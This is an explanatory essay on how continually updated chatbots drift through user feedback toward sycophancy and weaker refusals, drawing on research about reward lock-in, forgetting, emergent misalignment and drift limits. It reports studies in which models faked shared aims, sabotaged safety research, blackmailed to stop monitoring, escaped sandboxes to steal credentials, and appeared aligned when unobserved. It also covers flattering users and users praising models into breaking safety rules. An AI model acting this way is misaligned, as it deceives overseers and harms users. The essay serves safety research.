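The reward gap is unlikely to stay the same for 30 rounds, because it depends on how users react to the current model. If they tire of flattery as it becomes more common, the gap shrinks, and agreement stops growing when the gap reaches zero. For example, if β·*g* is 0.1 at 30% agreement and falls steadily to zero at 60%, agreement levels off at 60%. The user is wrong on all of these prompts, so 60% of the answers would still endorse a false claim.

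The best evidence that people tire of an ingratiating chatbot concerns warmth rather than agreement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions "relationship-seeking", with jokes, displays of emotion and personal disclosures, and others cold and formal. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the relationship-seeking versions had become less appealing and partly because participants had come to like the cold ones more. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, and ratings of helpfulness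 hardly differed. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overstate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

However, the participants' attachment did not fade with their enjoyment. Each week they reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. It grew faster with the warm versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers describe this as a gap between "wanting" and "liking". If a developer bases the reward on ratings, it might stop favouring warmth after a few weeks, while a reward based on how often people return might go on favouring it.

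A study of sycophancy itself found less sign of user fatigue. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than users of the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster among them, even though the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. Other ratings stayed flat or declined slightly.

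In the study by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, a broader measure of how connected and understood people felt declined, and fastest with the warm versions. The two studies used different models, topics and questions, so they don't show whether people tire of agreement, or how quickly.

#### Stable is not the same as good

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of models that change their own data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, it uses outcomes that the old model helped to cause.

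A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower error when each is measured on the data it produces. The stable and optimal models can differ. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's chance of heads depends partly on a known feature, with strength μ, and partly on the model's own parameter, with strength ε. Retraining settles on a parameter of μ/(1 − ε), but the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If both strengths are 0.2, the stable parameter is 0.25 and the optimal one is 0.33.

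Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is suitably bowl-shaped and the data don't shift too much in response to the model. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adds that plain retraining can be suboptimal even when the data shift in a simple way, and that regularisation, a penalty on the model's parameters, corrects this.

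"Optimal" here refers only to the developer's measure of error. The bank could predict every default correctly while its interest rates ruined some borrowers. Likewise, users could learn nothing true from a model whose reward model predicted every thumbs-up correctly.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the theory to models with a strong influence on their data. His example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the most promising ones prominently, which makes people watch them longer. He splits the outcome into a stable signal *f**, such as the quality of the video, and the influence of the deployed model *f_t*. With strengths *a* and *b* for the two parts and a penalty δ on large predictions, retraining gives

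*f_(t+1)* = (*a* · *f** + *b* · *f_t*) / (1 + δ)

If *b* lies between 0 and 1 + δ, the predictions converge to a multiple of the stable signal, however weak that signal is. A large enough penalty always satisfies this condition. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on the site's ranking and 10% on quality, yet repeated optimisation still ends up ranking by quality. With no penalty and *b* at 1, the predictions have no stable point and grow by the same amount each round. The log-odds of agreeing grow in the same way when each checkpoint becomes the next reference.

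This result is reassuring about one kind of feedback loop. If a reward model rates a style of answer highly only because earlier versions made it common, suitably regularised retraining should gradually correct the error. But retraining would preserve the stable signal, which is whatever part of users' reactions does not depend on the model. For a video site this may be quality, but for a chatbot it also includes any lasting preference for agreement.

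### How agreeable answers change the people who rate them

The stable signal may change if talking to an agreeable model changes what people believe or want. The strongest evidence for an immediate change comes from Cheng and colleagues, who published their final results in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

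Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. When participants discussed a conflict from their own lives, those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the non-sycophantic one, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants only read about a conflict. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

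Participants also trusted the sycophantic versions more and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Many described these versions as objective or fair. The study compared a model that endorsed the user's actions with one that disapproved of them, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of criticism rather than enjoyment of agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by including a neutral chatbot. When they let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

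Someone who leaves a conversation more certain of being right may plausibly give a lower rating to the next answer that disagrees, which would widen the reward gap over time. Cheng and colleagues measured only one conversation per person and asked about intentions rather than measuring later use. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks and found that the sycophantic chatbot moved its users 0.37 points on a seven-point scale toward preferring AI advice over advice from friends and family. But this shift appeared early and then persisted, so it is not evidence of a preference that keeps growing. The argument that the training loop changes its own raters depends on people rating corrections lower after using a sycophantic model than other people do, and neither study tested this.

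#### What training rewards when preferences can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system would learn if it could change its users' preferences. In the paper's framework, the reward for an action depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him one, but this turns him into a believer, who then gives it 100 points for each one after that. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's approval over a long enough period will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

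Retraining the reward model may not help. Once Bob believes conspiracy theories, his new feedback will confirm that he wants more of them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The same could happen to a person who has come to rely on a chatbot's praise, because new ratings would reflect that preference without showing that it was acquired.

Most updates from thumbs or accepted edits reward only the user's immediate reaction. They give a model no credit for making a user easier to please next month, so any such change would be a side effect. If the developer instead rewards retention or satisfaction over several months, a model could raise its reward by changing the user. But a longer horizon helps in another of the paper's examples, where clickbait gets clicks today and destroys trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons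 partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. They also compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's past, present or possible preferences should count. All eight either permit undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that in some cases it may do nothing. They use mathematics and small constructed examples, so they identify incentives but don't measure how strongly any existing chatbot responds to them.

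### Which reactions the developer receives

The group of people who give feedback can change even if no individual does. Suppose that half of a product's users prefer the agreeing answer in 70% of comparisons and the other half in 40%. Overall, users choose it 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.2. If half of the second group leaves because the chatbot is too flattering, the remaining users choose agreement 60% of the time, and the gap doubles to 0.4. The next update makes the model more agreeable, which may drive away more of the second group.

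These numbers are invented, and the evidence that users leave selectively in this way is indirect. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic model, and OpenAI's test users were more likely to return daily to the GPT-4o version it later withdrew. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, about 16% of the people with a chatbot dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between the chatbot styles. But participants were paid and received a bonus for finishing, so they had a reason to keep using a chatbot they disliked.

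The model's answers also limit what users can react to. If the model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, 1,000 answers to them include 700 corrections to rate, compared with only 10 if it agrees 99% of the time. If users had meanwhile grown tired of flattery, the developer would have very few rated corrections to learn this from.

A stored chat history can push a model's answers further toward agreement before any update takes place. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this history, and measured how often the answers failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

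A memory profile distilled from the history had the largest effect on three of the models, raising agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full history but did not change significantly with the profile, and GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. In Meta's test with invented profiles, the increases also varied widely between models. Artificial conversations unconnected to any participant raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini, so some of the effect does not depend on information about the user.

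The weights stayed fixed throughout the study. If a developer later trained on users' reactions to such answers, the model could learn some of the added agreement that had previously depended on context, and then show it to users with no stored history. This follows from how the updates work, but the study did not test it.

#### Why approval cannot reveal the cause

If approval rises for a year, the answers may have improved, the critical users may have left, or the remaining ones may have become easier to please. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that behaviour alone is not always enough to tell such cases apart. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose one option works 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then experiences it as working 0.4 + 0.5 ×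 0.6 = 70% of the time and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does work 70% of the time, so the two users cannot be told apart however long an observer watches their choices.

This proof covers a fixed bias. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more when they already expect good ones. They do prove that a user with this bias can get stuck with an inferior option forever, which they call a confirmation trap. An observer could detect the bias by making the option fail several times in a row and checking whether the user gives it up. A company could hardly do this with medical or financial advice, but it could look at outcomes as well as choices.

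### Why agreement is harder to remove from weights

Deleting a memory profile ends its effect at once, but sycophancy in the weights can't be deleted this way and can persist after its cause is gone. In the calculation with a moving reference, if the developer removes the bias after 30 rounds, so that agreeing and correcting answers earn the same reward, agreement stays at 90% because equal rewards leave the log-odds unchanged. Bringing it back to 30% would take another 30 rounds with an equally large bias toward correction. If the reference were still the original model, agreement would return to 30% in the first round after the bias was removed.

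The developer can also restore an old checkpoint, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since. If sycophancy has built up gradually, the developer may not know which checkpoint to choose. No single round in the example raises agreement by more than 2.5 percentage points, so no release stands out as the cause. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback removed the most obvious flattery but restored a version that was also sycophantic.

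Restoring a checkpoint does not change the text the withdrawn model has already produced. That text can return as training data through pages people publish online or through stored conversations. Cursor used stored conversations for Grok 4.5.

Hardt analyzes a language model trained repeatedly on a mixture of its own output and data from a fixed, high-quality source. If the model's output makes up a share λ of each new training set, the model's distance from the high-quality source is multiplied by λ each round. With equal amounts of both, the distance halves every round. With only 10% of the data from the high-quality source, it halves in about seven rounds. If the developer keeps all earlier data and adds new data with the same 10% share, each halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

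These results assume that the returning text is a fair sample of what the model wrote, but users probably save and publish the answers they like. Suppose that 10% of the answers in the good source agree with a mistaken user, that half of each training set is model output, and that agreeing answers are twice as likely as corrections to return. The model's rate of agreement would approach 10% if all answers were equally likely to return, but with this selection it settles at 25%. At that rate, agreeing answers make up 40% of the returning text, and the average of 40% and 10% is 25%. The fresh data keep agreement from growing without limit but don't bring it down to the level of the source. The source may also get worse if text that developers take for human writing increasingly comes from chatbots.

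### Measurements over several rounds

No one appears to have published measurements of sycophancy across many successive updates of a deployed model. Yao and colleagues compared checkpoints from different stages of training before release. Williams and colleagues trained models that became more harmful from round to round, but the ratings came from simulated users, so the results give little evidence of how quickly this would happen with real users.

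*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of repetition. It found that repeating the same training mostly changes nothing further, which is evidence against assuming that every trait grows with every round. Sycophancy was one of the personas it tested, with prompts such as a plan to max out several credit cards for a trip to Bali. The exceptions included two other personas, "Bliss" and "Lucky", which became stronger under a range of batch sizes when researchers applied DPO continually to Qwen3-4B. High learning rates also amplified them but made the model quite incoherent. In a product, users would probably notice incoherence sooner than a gradual increase in agreement.

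Kirk and colleagues come closest to measuring commercial models over the long run, though this work too covers warmth instead of agreement. They gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking the answers were on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. This fits the idea that competition for users' approval gradually changes how models behave. But the models came from many developers with different training methods, so the trend could equally reflect deliberate decisions to make chatbots friendlier.

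## Effects of updates beyond the behaviour that users rated

The calculations for repeated updates assume that training can change how much a model agrees with users without changing its other behaviour. In a real model, the same weights produce flattery, arithmetic, code and refusals, so an update based on one kind of answer also changes others.

Suppose a user rates answer *a*, and training moves the weights a small step in the direction *R* · *g_a*. As in the update for Tab, *R* is the reward and *g_a* is ∇ log π(*a* | *s*), the direction that most increases the answer's probability. For any other answer *b*, to any other prompt, the logarithm of its probability then changes by approximately

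η · *R* · (*g_a* · *g_b*)

where η is the size of the step. To get the dot product *g_a* · *g_b*, multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. Take an invented model with only two weights, in which *a* is a cheerful reply with gradient (3, 1) and *b* is a refusal to help with something dangerous, with gradient (−2, 1). The dot product is −5. If η · *R* is 0.01, rewarding the cheerful reply makes the refusal about 5% less probable, although nobody rated a refusal. For unrelated prompts the effect of one step is usually tiny, but a training run adds up a great many steps.

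*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in their gradients or in the model's internal representations. This fine-tuning made the model less safe.

### Refusals under ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on school maths problems. Both became substantially less safe, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such training disrupts the mechanism that sends harmful requests to a refusal. On this view, refusals break easily, but developers can also restore them.

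The training method can change how an update affects a model's safety. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. They tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training in mathematics or coding. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.

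The average makes reinforcement learning look a little safer than it was. Part of the fall came from a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests in the largest test set before reinforcement learning, so its rate could drop a long way. The fairest comparison is between three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which gave harmful answers to 9.9% of that set. The rate rose to 15.7% after reinforcement learning, and to 27.5% and 50.3% in the two models trained by imitation. On the four smaller sets, reinforcement learning changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. The imitation models also learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

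Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, separated the two better by training the same models on the same tasks with imitation and with reinforcement learning. For imitation, they used correct answers from a larger model. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. The table gives both results in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

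| Model and training task | Gain, imitation | Loss elsewhere, imitation | Gain, reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
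| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's use of on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning had little effect in most cases. Imitation also caused far less forgetting when the model wrote a new set of correct answers before each pass through the data, but one set written by the original model was not enough. This is probably because on-policy training only shifts probability among answers the model already gives, whereas imitation trains it to copy another writer's habits along with the correct answer. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a very simple classifier, that learning a task's style can disrupt earlier knowledge even when every example is correct.

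*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depended mainly on how far training had moved the model from its original behaviour on the new task, measured as a KL divergence. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models and 96% in a small image classifier. For the classifier, the researchers could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to its original behaviour, and training it to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning forgets less because it tends to find solutions close to the original behaviour. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. In one pair of their runs, a model at a divergence of 3.0 lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while one at 9.2 lost 11.9. A small divergence therefore suggests, but doesn't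 guarantee, that a model has kept its other abilities.

These are all laboratory results, mostly from models with at most 8 billion parameters. They suggest that frequent updates in a loop like Cursor's should cause less forgetting than periodic retraining that imitates stored conversations with other models, because the loop learns from the current checkpoint's own actions. Developers who retrain by imitation can mix in the model's own answers to earlier tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when such answers made up 10% of the data, the average loss on earlier tasks fell from 13.9 points to 0.7 in the worst case it tested.

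### Refusals that users dislike

Training a model on its own answers does not protect an old behaviour if the reward favours dropping it. Cho and colleagues prove a result much like the covariance theorem for agreement. At the exact optimum, the share of safe answers changes only if safe answers tend to earn more or less reward than unsafe ones. Rewarding correct maths answers should therefore leave safety about the same, because correctness has little to do with safety. The proof treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out side effects between prompts through shared weights. This may be why one of their models still became less safe on the largest test set.

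User ratings do not meet the condition, because people are often annoyed when a model refuses their request. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, that complying receives 0.5 more reward than refusing, that nothing else in the reward favours refusing, and that β is 1. One round of training lowers the refusal rate to 92%, a change that a developer could easily miss. If each checkpoint becomes the reference for the next round, the refusal rate falls to 61% after five rounds and 11% after ten.

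There is evidence from real conversations that users do push in this direction. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 186,000 user reactions from WildChat. Some users had complained about correct refusals, so the researchers used a language model to find and fix the resulting labels. It fixed only about 572, or 0.3% of the data. The table shows how often their smaller reward model, trained with and without this correction, chose the right answer from a pair.

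| Request | Right answer | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Refusal | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model learned to score answers above refusals almost regardless of the request. Larger datasets wouldn't remove this bias if users kept complaining about refusals at the same rate. The correction, however, made the reward model score refusals of harmless requests too highly. These figures describe the reward model and don't show how much a language model trained on it would change. Meta's classifier for heart reactions, trained on data from real users, also gave low scores to justified refusals.

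People may also dislike it when a model admits it doesn't know something. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with a statement that the system could not answer. Adding an explanation raised their satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction across all answers remained slightly lower than when the system never refused. Training on such ratings would therefore favour invented answers, although explanations could weaken this effect.

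### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

An update can also produce misbehaviour that nobody rewarded. Betley and colleagues drew attention to this in 2025 with an experiment described in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). After fine-tuning on insecure code whose flaws were hidden from the user, a model gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment; a misaligned model acts on aims its developers would reject. Milder training can have a similar effect. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating also cheated at chess and, in some answers, talked about subjugating humanity.

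In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, which is closer to how companies train models today. After learning to cheat on coding tasks with exploitable tests, the models pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests contained deliberate errors, and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time. An automated auditor then probed the models for misbehaviour, and two further scenarios gave them a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or to frame a colleague. Misbehaviour rose as cheating became more common, but not in runs where the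 model never learned to cheat.

Inoculation prompting, which describes cheating as acceptable in the training instructions, greatly reduced the misbehaviour that came with learning to cheat. The model cheated just as much, but it scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. The technique may not work on all models, since another group found no measurable benefit in the ones it tested.

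Jose and Stastny also tried to build in this protection beforehand, which would be more useful for a model that keeps learning after release. They trained a model on about 56,000 generated documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then defended this view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated views therefore didn't predict how it would respond to further training.

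In a larger experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never carried out unauthorised attacks. When no score was evidently at stake, however, the trained model appeared aligned, so ordinary behavioural tests would probably have missed the change.

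None of these experiments used ratings from a product's users, and all of them rewarded cheating far more consistently than users are likely to. Still, a deployed model can learn to cheat, as Composer did with its broken tool calls, though Cursor reported no wider misbehaviour. Learning to flatter might cause less wider misbehaviour than learning to cheat, because a model may not associate flattery with bad intentions. But the model that Williams and colleagues trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings, which its training had not included. A model trained on approval might learn to behave differently when it expects a rating, much as the Opus-sized model did when a score was at stake.

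### Whether good behaviour carries over

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow source, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* by giving older Claude models fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A much smaller dataset, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well, even though the model never practised resisting temptation itself. The model trained on it also did better on a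 separate, broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered, because the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it had the same aim as the earlier training. The researchers say they are not claiming that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the reward encourages it. A reward based on user approval could likewise work against the earlier training.

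Alignment training also often fails to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude 4's blackmail on safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not prepare the model for work with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of early alignment training often disappeared during later training and did not extend to more realistic tests. Good behaviour can carry over, but this seems to require carefully written training data that explains the reasons for the behaviour.

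A thumbs-up on an honest correction rewards that answer without indicating whether the user valued its honesty, tone or length. What the model learns from the rating also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training and found that they could adopt different values, depending on the documents each had been trained on beforehand. The same ratings could therefore affect two companies' models differently.

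### Less control over what training rewards

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a 2026 series on continual learning, argues that developers lose control over these effects when models learn in use. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, a model learns from whatever work people give it, and doing well at that work becomes the training objective. The essay compares this with how jobs can change people. Someone paid by the billable hour may become less honest about time, and someone paid for engagement may drift toward attention-grabbing content. Some jobs would probably corrupt a model, though not all, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict how what it learned would generalise.

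The essay describes two further ways a model's goals could change. A model that reflects on conflicts between its values might resolve them by adopting a simpler principle that its developers would reject, and updates could make that change permanent. Goals could also spread between copies of a model through shared memory or weights, especially goals that involve influencing other copies. These arguments concern more capable agents than those companies now update from user reactions. The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree about how much such agents would reflect on their goals.

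The argument about control is better supported. The 572 mislabelled refusals in WildChat show how users can reward something a developer never intended. But a company that trains on user reactions still designs the reward and chooses which reactions to use, so it loses only some of its control. The essay suggests giving a model a little character training before each new release. The results of Kutasov and colleagues make this plausible, but nobody has shown that the effects would last through months of training on user ratings.

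### Influence by a few users

The changes described so far can happen without anyone meaning harm, but some users may try to steer a model on purpose. According to *Safety Offset Learning*, several studies have found that small amounts of deliberately harmful training data can make a model unsafe. Since all users share the same weights, the effects would also reach people who gave none of the feedback. These studies used laboratory fine-tuning, so they don't measure how often users succeed in doing this through a real product's feedback buttons.

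Real conversations contain feedback that a developer shouldn't take at face value. Liu and colleagues found that people on Chatbot Arena praised models to encourage them to keep breaking their safety rules. Even a few such reactions can matter if few other people rate that kind of answer. In Peng and colleagues' study, 0.3% of the labels were enough to reverse the reward model's preference on sensitive requests, without any sign that the users had coordinated.

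They also found that reward models performed better when the same amount of reaction data came from ten times as many users. Using more people probably reduces each person's influence, but it doesn't correct a bias that many of them share. Filtering may also be harder when a model learns continually. The essay on continual learning points out that a malicious user could supply harmful material one item at a time, whereas a company that receives a whole dataset at once can inspect it for patterns.

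## Testing, limiting and reversing updates

A safety test evaluates a particular checkpoint of a model. If a coding assistant refuses to write malware in January and its weights change in February, the January result is only indirect evidence about the February model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that test results for a continually learning model have a half-life. In one of its scenarios, training on user satisfaction gradually weakens a model's refusals because many of the users who object to them are security professionals with legitimate reasons. The original test results no longer describe the model's refusals, even though nobody attacked the model.

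Developers test a model extensively before release and publish the results in a model card. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote with slides updated in February 2026, Chan argues that this process is too expensive to repeat continually, as is the large-scale reinforcement learning that gives a model much of its desired behaviour.

Some tests are also too slow to finish before the next update. Cursor's whole update cycle took about five hours, including an automated test suite. At that pace, a model would go through about 67 checkpoints in the 14 days Meta needed to find out whether a new user had stayed, and about 134 in the four weeks Kirk and colleagues needed to show that people tire of a warm chatbot. Experts who probe a model for dangerous knowledge would also struggle to finish within one cycle.

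Even when releases are frequent, testers can evaluate each checkpoint because it stays fixed while people use it. A test result becomes outdated as the model's behaviour changes, so the results of a refusal test remain largely valid after hundreds of updates if those updates barely affect refusals. Developers can therefore make old results last longer by limiting what each update changes, and use quick tests to find out when to repeat slow ones.

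### Changing the signal

Using raters other than the user keeps a user's mistaken belief from deciding the reward. However, hiring them takes money and time, and strangers have to read users' conversations. These raters also lack the user's context, and the paid crowdworkers in Meta's audit favoured agreement too. A cheaper option is to keep the users' ratings and have independent raters identify false claims in a sample of conversations. The developer can then measure how often users prefer the answer that agrees with the false claim. In the earlier calculation, a preference of 52.5% was enough to raise agreement from 30% to 90% over thirty rounds. Distinguishing 52.5% from an even split at two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons.

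Training on delayed outcomes, as in hindsight feedback, is harder to game with false promises, but it slows updates. A developer who can't wait could update on users' immediate reactions, then check whether those reactions predicted the outcomes seen weeks later.

#### A truth serum without an answer key

A third kind of signal does not depend on the user's reaction. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys without known right answers. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted. The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so that those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than those who don't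 hold it. Each respondent can therefore expect their honest answer to be the one the group is most likely to underestimate.

Mytsyk and colleagues treated 64 answers by the same model to the same prompt as the respondents. Each prompt contained a true/false question and a user's opinion about it. The reward for an answer was

log(actual share of this answer / predicted share) − KL(actual shares ‖ this response's prediction)

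where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the 64 predictions. Suppose that 25% of the answers agree with a mistaken user and that every response predicted 35%. The first part of the reward is then log(0.25 / 0.35) = −0.34 for agreeing and log(0.75 / 0.65) = +0.14 for correcting, so training favours correction. But if every response predicted only 15%, agreeing would earn +0.51 and correcting −0.13. The second part of the reward penalises inaccurate predictions to prevent this. When the researchers removed it, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

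They trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others, with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the questions before training and on 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did slightly better, reducing the share of changed answers to 1%, and used about one eightieth of the computing power. The truth serum is therefore useful mainly where nobody has the correct answers.

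The result is promising but narrow. On three of the four other models tested, the training did little or nothing for these true/false questions. All five models did hold their position longer in conversations with several rounds of pressure. For one model, the researchers had to choose the checkpoint by hand using the correct answers. The second part of the reward also worked almost as well alone, even though it doesn't depend on which answer the response gave, and the researchers can't explain why.

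The method has two further weaknesses for a model that learns from users. It rewards what the model believes, so the truth serum will preserve any popular mistake that earlier updates have taught. It also needs some disagreement among the 64 answers. If all of them agree with the user, each gets the same reward for its answer, and training can't favour correction. A model that agrees 99% of the time would produce 64 agreeing answers about half the time. A developer could mix true/false questions of this kind into every update to offset the effect of user ratings, but would have to start before sycophancy had built up. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

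### Limits during the update

Keeping the originally tested model as the reference stops small biases from adding up, but it also holds back useful learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a related rule for regulators, called a drift bound. It would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and to be tested again if it exceeds that distance.

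It is difficult to choose how to measure the distance. Suppose that users make a false claim in 1% of prompts, and that updates raise the model's agreement with those claims from 5% to 50%. The divergence on these prompts is 0.83, but averaged over all prompts it is only 0.008. If the model also starts 20% of its answers with a greeting, up from 10%, that adds 0.044. The greetings would therefore count five times as much as the sycophancy towards a limit on average divergence. Developers can measure drift separately on prompts where the user is wrong, or where the model ought to refuse, but this protects only the behaviour they thought to include.

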